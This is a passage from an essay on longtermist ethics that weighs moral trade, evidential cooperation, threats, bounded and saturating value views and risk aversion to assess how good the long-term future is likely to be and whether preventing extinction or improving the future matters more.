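Some writers think that distant agents could fund shared goods together without any contact or enforcement, through "evidential cooperation in large worlds" (ECL). The usual illustration is a game between two computer programs with identical code, in which each does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Since each program can expect the other to do whatever it does, both have a reason to cooperate. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, applies this reasoning to civilisations too far apart ever to affect one another. If the universe contains enough agents who decide much as we do, funding a widely shared good is evidence that a vast number of others are funding it too, and free-riding is evidence that they are free-riding. Forethought suggests that each dollar could in effect bring more than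 10³⁰ dollars of the shared good, even for a world dictator. Many philosophers, however, hold that people should judge a choice by what it causes, not by what it reveals about strangers beyond their reach. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents' decisions may be correlated mainly with those of agents who already share their values, which would leave them little to gain by compromising. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts the theory but doubts that anyone can act on it, because we may know too little about what distant agents want. Uncertainty also shrinks the gains. In one of Treutlein's models, halving the probability that another agent has different values cuts the gains from cooperating to about a quarter.

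### Trading with people who want something else

Owners who share no goal can still make moral trades, in which each does something the other thinks good. In an example from Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015), Victoria is a vegetarian to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the poor, but he thinks animals don't matter morally and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. If Victoria gives money to the poor and Paul stops eating meat in return, both can think the world is better for it.

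A minority could use deals like this to secure decent treatment for beings that everybody else ignores. Suppose indifferent owners hold 99 per cent of all resources, and treating their digital workers well would reduce the workers' output by 0.1 per cent. Altruists with the remaining 1 per cent could compensate the owners in full by giving up about a tenth of what they have. If good treatment reduced output by 2 per cent, the altruists' entire share would cover only about half of the workers. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such trades a significant reason for optimism. They also expect that AI advisers will find and negotiate deals that people would miss today, and that contracts will become much harder to break.

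Paying people to stop doing harm can encourage them to start doing it to get paid. Moorhouse and MacAskill give buying a caged bird to set it free as an example of moral trade. In parts of Asia, many worshippers do this to gain religious merit, so trappers catch wild birds to sell to them. Similarly, an owner who heard that altruists were paying for kinder treatment could create miserable workers just to collect the payment.

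A majority could also ban what a minority most wants to buy. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this with the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which someone who values only pleasure might see as bans on some of the best things money can buy.

Many values take very little to satisfy. An environmentalist may want only to preserve Earth's ecosystems, and would lose nothing if somebody else filled distant galaxies with joy. If a thousand groups each wanted one galaxy for their own idea of a good society, satisfying all of them would take a twenty-millionth of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we should aim to do this, because nobody knows which moral view is correct and one of these groups' views might be. This approach works only for people who do not mind what happens elsewhere,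 so it would not satisfy someone who wants slavery to exist nowhere.

Two groups with linear values usually have much less to offer each other. Forethought gives the example of one owner who cares only about pleasure and another who cares only about freedom, each with a galaxy. If they act separately, each gets one galaxy's worth of what they want. Cooperating could at most double that, and only if they filled both galaxies with a society that was almost ideal for both pleasure and freedom. If the best compromise were 60 per cent as good as the ideal by each standard, each owner would get 1.2 galaxies' worth. If it were only 40 per cent as good, each would get 0.8, and they would do better apart. A hundred owners could gain a hundredfold only if they found one kind of society that was almost ideal by all hundred of their standards.

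Similar values do not always make trade easier. Two people who each want the universe to worship a different god have nothing to trade, since nobody can fully worship both, but either of them could probably reach an agreement with an environmentalist. Trade may also become much harder once everyone is comfortable, because their remaining wants may be linear in resources.

Joint funding avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require a society that satisfies everyone's first choice. The owners of the million galaxies all had different first choices but shared a second choice, which they valued much less. How much linear owners can gain from one another therefore depends mostly on whether they share a second choice.

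### Joint funding of bad or worthless ends

The arithmetic of the worked example applies to any shared good. If ten billion owners each valued a dollar spent on punishing wrongdoers at five trillionths of a unit, all of them would gain by together spending $99 trillion on punishment. Few retributivists want punishment without limit, but if owners did value it linearly, even a weak desire for it could make this spending worthwhile to them.

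Small differences in popularity could also determine which shared wishes get funded. Suppose six billion owners wanted punishment and the other four billion wanted flourishing civilisations, and each owner valued their shared wish at five trillionths of a unit per dollar spent on it. The six billion would find it worthwhile to act together, because a dollar from each of them would add 0.03 units for every member of the group, while the same arrangement among the four billion would add only 0.02, which is too little. About $58 trillion would go to punishment, and the four billion would spend nearly all their money on simulations of themselves.

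Forethought acknowledges that people might jointly fund excessive punishment, or set aside large parts of space as lifeless nature preserves, when spending the resources on themselves would have been better. On the total view, this is clearly true if they would otherwise have made happy copies of themselves. Forethought does not expect such cases to dominate, because people's values are seldom directly opposed. That reason is somewhat reassuring about punishment, but less so about lifeless preserves, which could crowd out happy lives even if nobody opposed happiness.

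### Threats

A trade leaves both sides at least as well off as if they had never met, but a threat does not. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not care about them. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, she spends them on something he thinks is worthless. If he refuses and she keeps her word, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably think the world would be better if Alice had never existed.

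Alice can threaten Bob without enjoying cruelty, so the evidence that few people want suffering for its own sake is little reassurance. She only has to know what Bob cares about and convince him that she would carry out the threat. The technology that makes trade easier would help her convince him, since owners might sign unbreakable contracts or rewrite their own goals so that they really would carry out a threat. Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by carrying it out. It could still happen if she had bound herself in advance and misjudged him, or if he refused on principle to avoid inviting more threats.

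A few executed threats could cancel large gains because they do so much harm for the resources they use. Let t be the share of all resources that goes into carrying out threats, and let k be the harm each of those units does, relative to the good that each other unit does. The total is

(1 − t) − k t

which is positive only if t is less than 1/(1 + k). If k is 1, threats would have to take up half of all resources to cancel the good. If k is 20, a little under 5 per cent is enough, and even 1 per cent would destroy about a fifth of the value. There are reasons to expect a high k. Suffering may count for more than happiness or take fewer resources to produce, and a threatener will choose whatever the target most fears. The margin is thinner still if most resources do no good in the first place. If altruists do all the good with 1 per cent of the resources and the rest has no effect on anyone,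 executed threats with a k of 20 would cancel it by using just 0.05 per cent.

Threats can also ruin the future for people whose idea of a good future is easy to satisfy. Suppose the good things in the universe can never be worth more than 100 in total, but bad things have no such limit. A few galaxies might bring the good close to 100. If each galaxy devoted to carrying out a threat subtracts 1, then 100 of them, out of 20 billion, bring the total down to zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this result depends on counting good and bad separately. If they are added together before the limit is applied, the billions of good galaxies easily make up for the 100 bad ones, and the total stays at 100. If people carry out threats on a small but meaningful scale, a mostly great future is still likely only on those views, of the ones they consider, that combine good and bad in this way and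 do not give bad things much more weight. On some of the others, the result could be worse than extinction.

Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the right moral view would be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are willing. Treutlein shows that a similar result is possible in formal models of bargaining. If each side prepares the fallback that most improves its bargaining position, their agreement can leave one of them worse off than if they had never bargained.

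Joint funding may increase the danger of threats, because a group that has agreed on what it values gives a threatener a single target. Forethought still expects such groups to benefit overall by their own standards. It makes an exception for people with suffering-focused views, who would face the full risk of threats but benefit less from what the group funds.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think society should try hard to prevent threats, even if that uses a lot of resources. A legal system that banned threats is the obvious answer, but they are not sure every group would agree to one or that it would last. Anyone who expected to gain from making threats would have a reason to oppose it. Little public research exists on alternatives, partly because spreading knowledge about threats could make them more common.

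If people came to share more of their values, threats would become less attractive, because carrying one out would destroy something the threatener also cared about. Such convergence would help even if it stopped far short of full agreement. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* makes this point and adds that people can protect themselves by hiding what they value. But people who hide their values also give up most of the benefits of moral trade and joint funding, since nobody can offer them a deal without knowing what they want.

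The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) suggests that agents could give themselves an extra goal that is otherwise meaningless. Bob might make himself care as much about preventing the creation of some harmless object as about preventing cruelty to animals. Alice could then threaten to make the objects instead, and if she carried out her threat, no animal would suffer. For this to work, Alice would have to believe Bob's new goal was sincere, and Bob would have to respond to threats against it just as he would to threats against animals. Otherwise she would threaten the animals.

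## What the argument implies for the expected value of the future

People can draw three conclusions from the cheap altruism argument: that the future will contain a vast amount of good, that the good in it will outweigh the bad, and that it will be nearly as good as anyone could make it. The table shows what each requires on the total view.

| Conclusion | What controllers must want | What must happen as a result |
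|---|---|---|
| Vast benefit | Some good for others, including the creation of new happy lives | At least a tiny share of resources goes to others' welfare |
| More good than bad | Others' happiness more than their suffering | The good outweighs all harm from by-products, cruelty, punishment and executed threats |
| Near the best achievable | The right kind of good, more than anything else they want without limit | Nearly all resources go to their best uses |

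If only a millionth of all resources goes to happy lives, the first conclusion holds, the second depends on how controllers use the rest, and the third fails.

Each of the three conclusions can also be about either the most likely future or the expected value of the future. The most likely future can be good even when the expected value is negative, and vice versa.

### Rare controllers with strong motives

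Suppose that a single controller will decide how to use all the resources. Let a future that puts everything into happiness be worth 1, a future that puts everything into equally intense suffering be worth −1, and extinction be worth 0. There is a 99 per cent chance that the controller puts 1 per cent of the resources into happiness and uses the rest in ways that affect nobody. There is a 1 per cent chance that it puts everything into suffering. The expected value is

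0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.0099 − 0.01 = −0.0001

The most likely future is wonderful by present standards, with 10³³ happy human lives on Bostrom's lower estimate. But the expected value is slightly below zero, because one controller that gives everything to its cause has as much effect as a hundred that each give 1 per cent.

The table shows the calculation with different numbers. In the last column, the chance of a cruel controller is still 1 per cent, and suffering counts 20 times as heavily as happiness.

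| Share an ordinary controller puts into happiness | One-in-a-million chance of a cruel controller | 0.1% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance, suffering counts 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | About 0 | −0.001 | −0.01 | −0.2 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.0001 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.4985 | 0.485 | 0.295 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.979 | 0.789 |

If ordinary controllers give only a millionth of their resources, as in the modest version of the argument, a one-in-a-million chance of a thoroughly cruel controller is enough to cancel the good they do. The expected value stays high even in the last column if they give nearly everything, as in the strong version.

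The opening example makes kind and cruel spending almost equal, which is much more pessimistic than the guesses that kind spending exceeds cruel spending by 40 to 1 or 10 to 1. If ordinary controllers give 1 per cent, a ratio of 40 to 1 implies about a one-in-4,000 chance of a wholly cruel future, and 10 to 1 implies about one in 1,000. These probabilities may be easier to judge than the ratios.

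Rare controllers can also raise the expected value. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a devoted altruist who puts everything into happiness, a 1 per cent chance of a cruel controller and a 94 per cent chance of an ordinary one who gives 1 per cent. The expected value is then 0.05 + 0.0094 − 0.01, or about 0.049, and the devoted altruists account for 84 per cent of the expected good. So someone could be optimistic about the future while thinking that slight kindness will contribute little.

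### How narrow the target is

Even generous controllers may achieve only a small part of what is possible. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the *Better Futures* essay series, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that the best futures are a narrow target. They define a best feasible future as one that would occur if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities. A near-best future has at least 90 per cent of that value, and a mostly-great one at least half. They measure value by comparing futures with gambles, so a future is worth half as much as a best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction.

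Moorhouse and MacAskill's main model treats the value of the future as a product of several factors, which might include happiness, freedom and diversity. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034. The best feasible future, taken as the one at the 99.99th percentile, scores about 0.64, so the average future achieves about 5 per cent of the best feasible value. Fewer than one in a hundred futures is mostly great. A very low score on one factor is enough to ruin a future that does well on all the others. In one of their examples, six factors average 0.78, but one of them is 0.03 and the product is only 0.02.

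The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society that reflected carefully might get most of them right together. If all five factors were always equal to each other, the average future would achieve about 17 per cent of the best feasible value, and about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great. The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, since none of its factors can be negative.

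Moorhouse and MacAskill list many choices that future people could get wrong without noticing. They might treat digital minds as property. Or they might give digital minds the vote and so hand them control of society, which would be a disaster if distinctively human values matter most. They might fill a galaxy with simple bliss when knowledge and friendship also matter, or with rich, striving lives when only conscious experience matters. Often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

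The best uses of resources may also be far better than good ones. If a typical generous use of a galaxy does a thousandth as much good as the best use, a controller who gives away 99.9 per cent of everything still achieves only about a thousandth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such gaps are likely. They mention a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds nobody has built yet, but it suggests that experiences vary widely even among people with similar brains.

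Moral reflection might help controllers aim correctly, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in their essay for Forethought that it probably won't bring most people to the same view. If there are objective moral facts, they may be so strange that people prefer not to learn them, or learn them and don't act on them. If there are no such facts, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach exactly the same view. Even two people who believed in maximising pleasure minus pain would have to agree on which experiences were best and which physical structures produced them most efficiently.

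Their essay also records how MacAskill's estimate of the future's value has changed. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some arguments in the later essay moved him closer to 10 per cent, and further analysis lowered the figure slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent.

These figures are averages, so a 5 per cent estimate could mean a one-in-twenty chance of a nearly perfect future and a nearly worthless one otherwise. On the total view, the figures are far too high to come from controllers who give only a millionth of their resources, so a 5 per cent estimate requires a real chance that a much larger share of resources will do good.

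### Small shares when value has a limit

If there is an upper limit to how much good humanity can do, a tiny share of resources may be enough to get close to it. Suppose that g star systems of flourishing people achieve g/(g + 1) of the maximum, so that one system achieves half. A millionth of 10²² stars is 10¹⁶ systems, which fall short of the maximum by about one part in 10¹⁶. On this view, a slightly kind controller could bring about a near-best future with resources it would hardly miss, provided it did no harm with the rest.

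That proviso is very hard to meet if the view counts good and bad separately, as in the earlier example of executed threats. If the view applies the same limit to each, one star system of equally intense suffering, which is one part in 10²² of the whole, subtracts half. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

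If the view instead subtracts bad from good before applying the limit, a future with more good than bad is almost always near the best achievable, so the second conclusion nearly implies the third. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly balanced the happy galaxies, adding a single happy star system would take the future from worth nothing to mostly great. They also warn that, on such a view, extinction may be preferable if bad has no lower limit, because even a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh all the possible gains.

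### Diminishing returns to similar lives

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, gives a different reason to doubt that value is linear. MacAskill compares a world of extremely varied, excellent lives with a world of the same size in which every life is a copy of the best one. The total view ranks the world of copies higher because its total welfare is slightly greater, but he finds the varied world better.

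In his proposal, every possible kind of experience has a place in a landscape, with similar experiences close together. Each happy experience adds value in a small area around its place, but it adds less if many similar experiences already exist. Each area also has a maximum value. In a simplified version with nine types of experience, a world of copies of one type is worth less than 6, however many copies there are, while a varied world can approach 9.

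How this affects the cheap altruism argument depends on how large the landscape is compared with the available resources. Suppose that x units of resources spent on one region yield x/(1 + x) units of value. If the affectable universe held only a hundredth of a unit for each region, a controller who spread a millionth of all resources evenly would achieve about a millionth of the possible value, much as on the total view. If it held a million units for each region, the same share of resources would achieve about half the possible value. Forethought suggests that coming close to the maximum would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, but nobody knows whether the resources within reach would be enough for that.

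On this view, value therefore rises nearly in proportion to population size when populations are small or varied, but not when they contain vast numbers of similar lives. Adding blissful copies of a galaxy's owner, which the total view counts as a good outcome, would soon add almost no value. A kind controller who filled every galaxy with the same happy mind would also waste most of them. Controllers would have to get variety right as well, but a small share of resources used for varied lives could be worth more than it is on the total view.

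MacAskill sees negative value as the proposal's biggest problem. If suffering also has diminishing returns, then in a world that already contains enough of it, adding vastly more could be acceptable for the sake of one life barely worth living. If the badness of suffering grows linearly while the value of happiness has a limit, a large enough future with even a little suffering in each galaxy is bad overall. In an infinite universe, other civilisations may already have filled the whole landscape, in which case, on the simplest version of the view, nothing humanity did could make the world better. MacAskill does not ask readers to accept the view outright. The view weakens the case for linear value but does not settle how much a small share can achieve.

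### Suffering-focused views and attitudes to risk

In draft work, MacAskill estimates that people who are uncertain between moral views should give bad things like suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things like happiness. If ordinary controllers give 1 per cent and the chance of a cruel controller is 0.1 per cent, the expected value is about 0.006 with a weight of 4 but very slightly negative with a weight of 10.

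People who think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering will prefer an empty universe to a future that contains such suffering. On their view, the slight kindness of rich controllers has value only if it prevents or relieves suffering, such as suffering in the controllers' own projects.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use two example policies to show how much the choice of view can matter. The cautious policy gives a 5 per cent chance of a best feasible future, a 90 per cent chance of a happy society confined to the solar system and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious policy gives a 70 per cent chance of a best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst feasible future. For illustration, they value the solar-system society at 0.0001 if good has no limit and at 0.8 if it has one. They value the worst future at −1,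 or at −10,000 if good has a limit and bad has none. These figures give the following expected values.

| Moral view | Cautious policy | Ambitious policy |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on both | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| A limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |

A person unsure which view is right can't just average the rows, because each view has its own scale. One could assume that all three views assign the same value to the difference between extinction and the best feasible future, which makes the ambitious policy look terrible. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this assumption because it implies that learning the affectable universe was a billion times larger would cut the unlimited view's influence to about a billionth of what it was, which they find absurd. Another way of comparing the views, which they consider plausible, favours the ambitious policy.

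Expected value also treats a sure outcome and a gamble with the same average as equally good, and many people do not. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, asked what follows if we give extra weight to the worst outcomes. He used a theory developed by Lara Buchak. For a gamble with a worse outcome u₁, a better outcome u₂ and a probability p of the better one, the theory gives the value

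u₁ + r(p) × (u₂ − u₁)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person might use r(p) = p² instead, which gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome.

Suppose survival brings a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 1 and a 10 per cent chance of a future worth −5. The expected value is 0.4. The risk-averse value is −5 + 0.81 × 6, or −0.14, so someone using this rule would rank extinction above survival. Pettigrew concludes that such rules sometimes recommend hastening extinction. He doesn't endorse this and expects many readers to reject the underlying assumptions about value or consequentialism instead.

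The result depends on assuming that extinction is certain to be worth exactly 0. If another civilisation might settle the same galaxies, its value is uncertain too. Risk aversion also makes it more valuable to prevent the worst outcomes while humanity survives. In this example, halving the chance of the bad future raises the expected value by 0.3 but the risk-averse value by about 0.56.

Dividing power among many people also reduces risk. With a single controller, the opening example has a 1 per cent chance of complete disaster and a risk-averse value of about −0.01. If thousands of independent controllers had the same mix of motives, nearly every future would be worth about −0.0001. The expected value is the same either way, but the risk-averse person would much prefer divided power.

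### Whether survival is good in expectation

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction, at least from causes other than AI, have positive expected value on many consequentialist views. They are more cautious about the value of settling space itself. They expect it to be positive on most of the views they consider, though not an overwhelming majority, and negative only on views that give suffering much more weight. They also give three further reasons for optimism about preventing extinction, all of which could appeal to someone pessimistic about settling space.

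Even someone who expects humanity's future to be bad may have three reasons to prevent extinction. First, others may settle the galaxies if humanity does not. Suppose a pessimist values a future settled by humanity's descendants at −1, and thinks that after our extinction there would be a 50 per cent chance of settlement by other beings, worth −3. Extinction then has an expected value of −1.5, which is worse than survival. Second, future people might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Third, efforts to prevent extinction often have other benefits. Preventing pandemics and nuclear war also prevents catastrophes that humanity would survive, but with worse values or less cooperation. One rough estimate is that this adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction itself.

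They give little weight to the popular argument that we should survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. Descendants good enough to refrain for moral reasons would probably have settled it well, while cruel or indifferent ones would settle it anyway. In their model, the 90 per cent range for the value of the future runs from −0.9 to 0.9, and the option of stopping later adds only 0.07.

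The critic who preferred the 10 to 1 ratio disputes several of these points. Someone who thinks human settlement of space is bad should prefer human survival only if settlement by others would be more than 1/p times as bad, where p is the chance that others would settle instead. If p is 10 per cent, their settlement would have to be more than ten times as bad as ours. Other civilisations would also probably start millions or billions of years later, when the expansion of space had put many galaxies out of reach, so they could do less harm. Any estimate of how others would behave is a guess, because we know of only one species that might settle space.

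The critic also doubts that later generations' moral reflection will reassure people with suffering-focused views. Species and cultures that want to continue tend to outlast those that do not, so our descendants may approve of spreading life whether or not it is good. This is a fair reason not to rely on their approval, but similar doubts apply to the intuition that nothing can outweigh extreme suffering, since people may be unable to imagine happiness on an astronomical scale. Small probabilities of large harms also matter. A one-in-a-million chance that our descendants would spread wildlife to a million planets like Earth would, in expectation, add as many wild animals as there are on Earth.

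The benefits of cooperation and stability are less decisive than Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest, because people who want them can promote them directly. These benefits are good reasons to support particular efforts to prevent extinction, but they do not show that survival itself has positive value.

Crawford concludes that we have no principled way to assign a precise probability to the future being good, because the future depends on a vast number of factors, many of them unknown, that will interact in complicated ways. In his model of competing groups, for example, small changes in growth rates determine whether altruists or fanatics end up in control.

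We still have to act, and refusing to name a probability does not make a decision neutral. Although this gives us no reason to choose one number over another, some conclusions hold across a whole range of probabilities. If ordinary controllers achieve 1 per cent of the best possible value and the chance of a cruel controller is between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the expected value could be from 0.009 to −0.04. We cannot tell whether that future is better than nothing, but halving the chance of a cruel controller would improve its expected value at every point in the range.

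Crawford could answer that we are just as uncertain about what our actions will do centuries from now. For instance, a rule meant to keep cruel people out of power might help a fanatical movement exclude its opponents. The reply is therefore more convincing for measures whose benefits follow fairly directly, such as making it harder for one person to seize control, than for attempts to steer a society's values over many generations.

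### Preventing extinction or improving what follows

The value of preventing extinction depends on how good the future would be. MacAskill multiplies the chance of survival, S, by the expected value of the future if we survive, F. He defines survival as avoiding any future of nearly zero value, whether that results from extinction or AI takeover. With S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent of the best feasible value, the total is 8 per cent. Guaranteeing survival would raise the total to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as large.

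Nobody can eliminate the risk of not surviving or raise F to 100 per cent, so the comparison shows only how much room there is for improvement. Cutting the risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, adds 0.2 points to expected value. Raising F, the value of the future if we survive, from 10 to 10.25 per cent adds the same amount. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think stopping a specific catastrophe this century is easier than influencing how people behave millions of years from now. MacAskill agrees that improving the future is probably harder, so he ranks the two aims as roughly equal priorities despite the 36-fold difference in potential gain.

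He adds that a world that only just avoids extinction is likely to be badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average. If F is 5 per cent in such worlds instead of 10 per cent, saving them is worth half as much as the simple calculation suggests.

The case for raising the chance of survival also depends more on the cheap altruism argument than the case for reducing the chance of a cruel controller does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the chance of a cruel controller is 1 per cent. If ordinary controllers give 99.9 per cent of their resources, as in the strong version, an extra percentage point of survival adds about 0.01 to the expected value, and halving the chance of a cruel controller adds about 0.008. If they give only 1 per cent, the extra point of survival very slightly lowers the expected value, but halving the chance of a cruel controller still adds 0.004.

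Anyone who accepts the strong version and weighs happiness and suffering equally therefore has an excellent reason to work on preventing extinction, while someone who accepts only the modest version has more reason to raise the share that goes to others, reduce harmful by-products and keep cruel people out of power. MacAskill's suggestions include preventing a small group from taking control, giving advanced AI good values as well as making it obedient, and deciding carefully who may claim resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. He would rather society reach a state from which it can find its way to a near-best future than commit now to a particular vision of one.

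Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is better to act on the possibility that people tend to arrive at similar values after reflection, because most people can have a larger effect if that is true. They think so even though gaining power for oneself may seem the surest way to improve the future if the best futures are such a narrow target. Their essay for Forethought considers a person with a billionth of the world's power who expects nobody else to come to share their values. The future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of what this person could achieve with complete control, and becoming a hundred times more powerful would raise that to only a millionth. If people do tend to arrive at similar values, the same person could do as much good by raising humanity's chance of survival by one part in 100,000, with F at 10 per cent.

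Pessimists about the future have good reasons not to try to bring about extinction. The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz warns that such attempts would discredit efforts to reduce suffering, betray people with other values and risk catastrophes that would leave humanity alive but crueller. Pessimists could also be wrong about the future. They can instead work to protect sentient beings from cruelty and neglect, which would be valuable whether or not the future is good overall.
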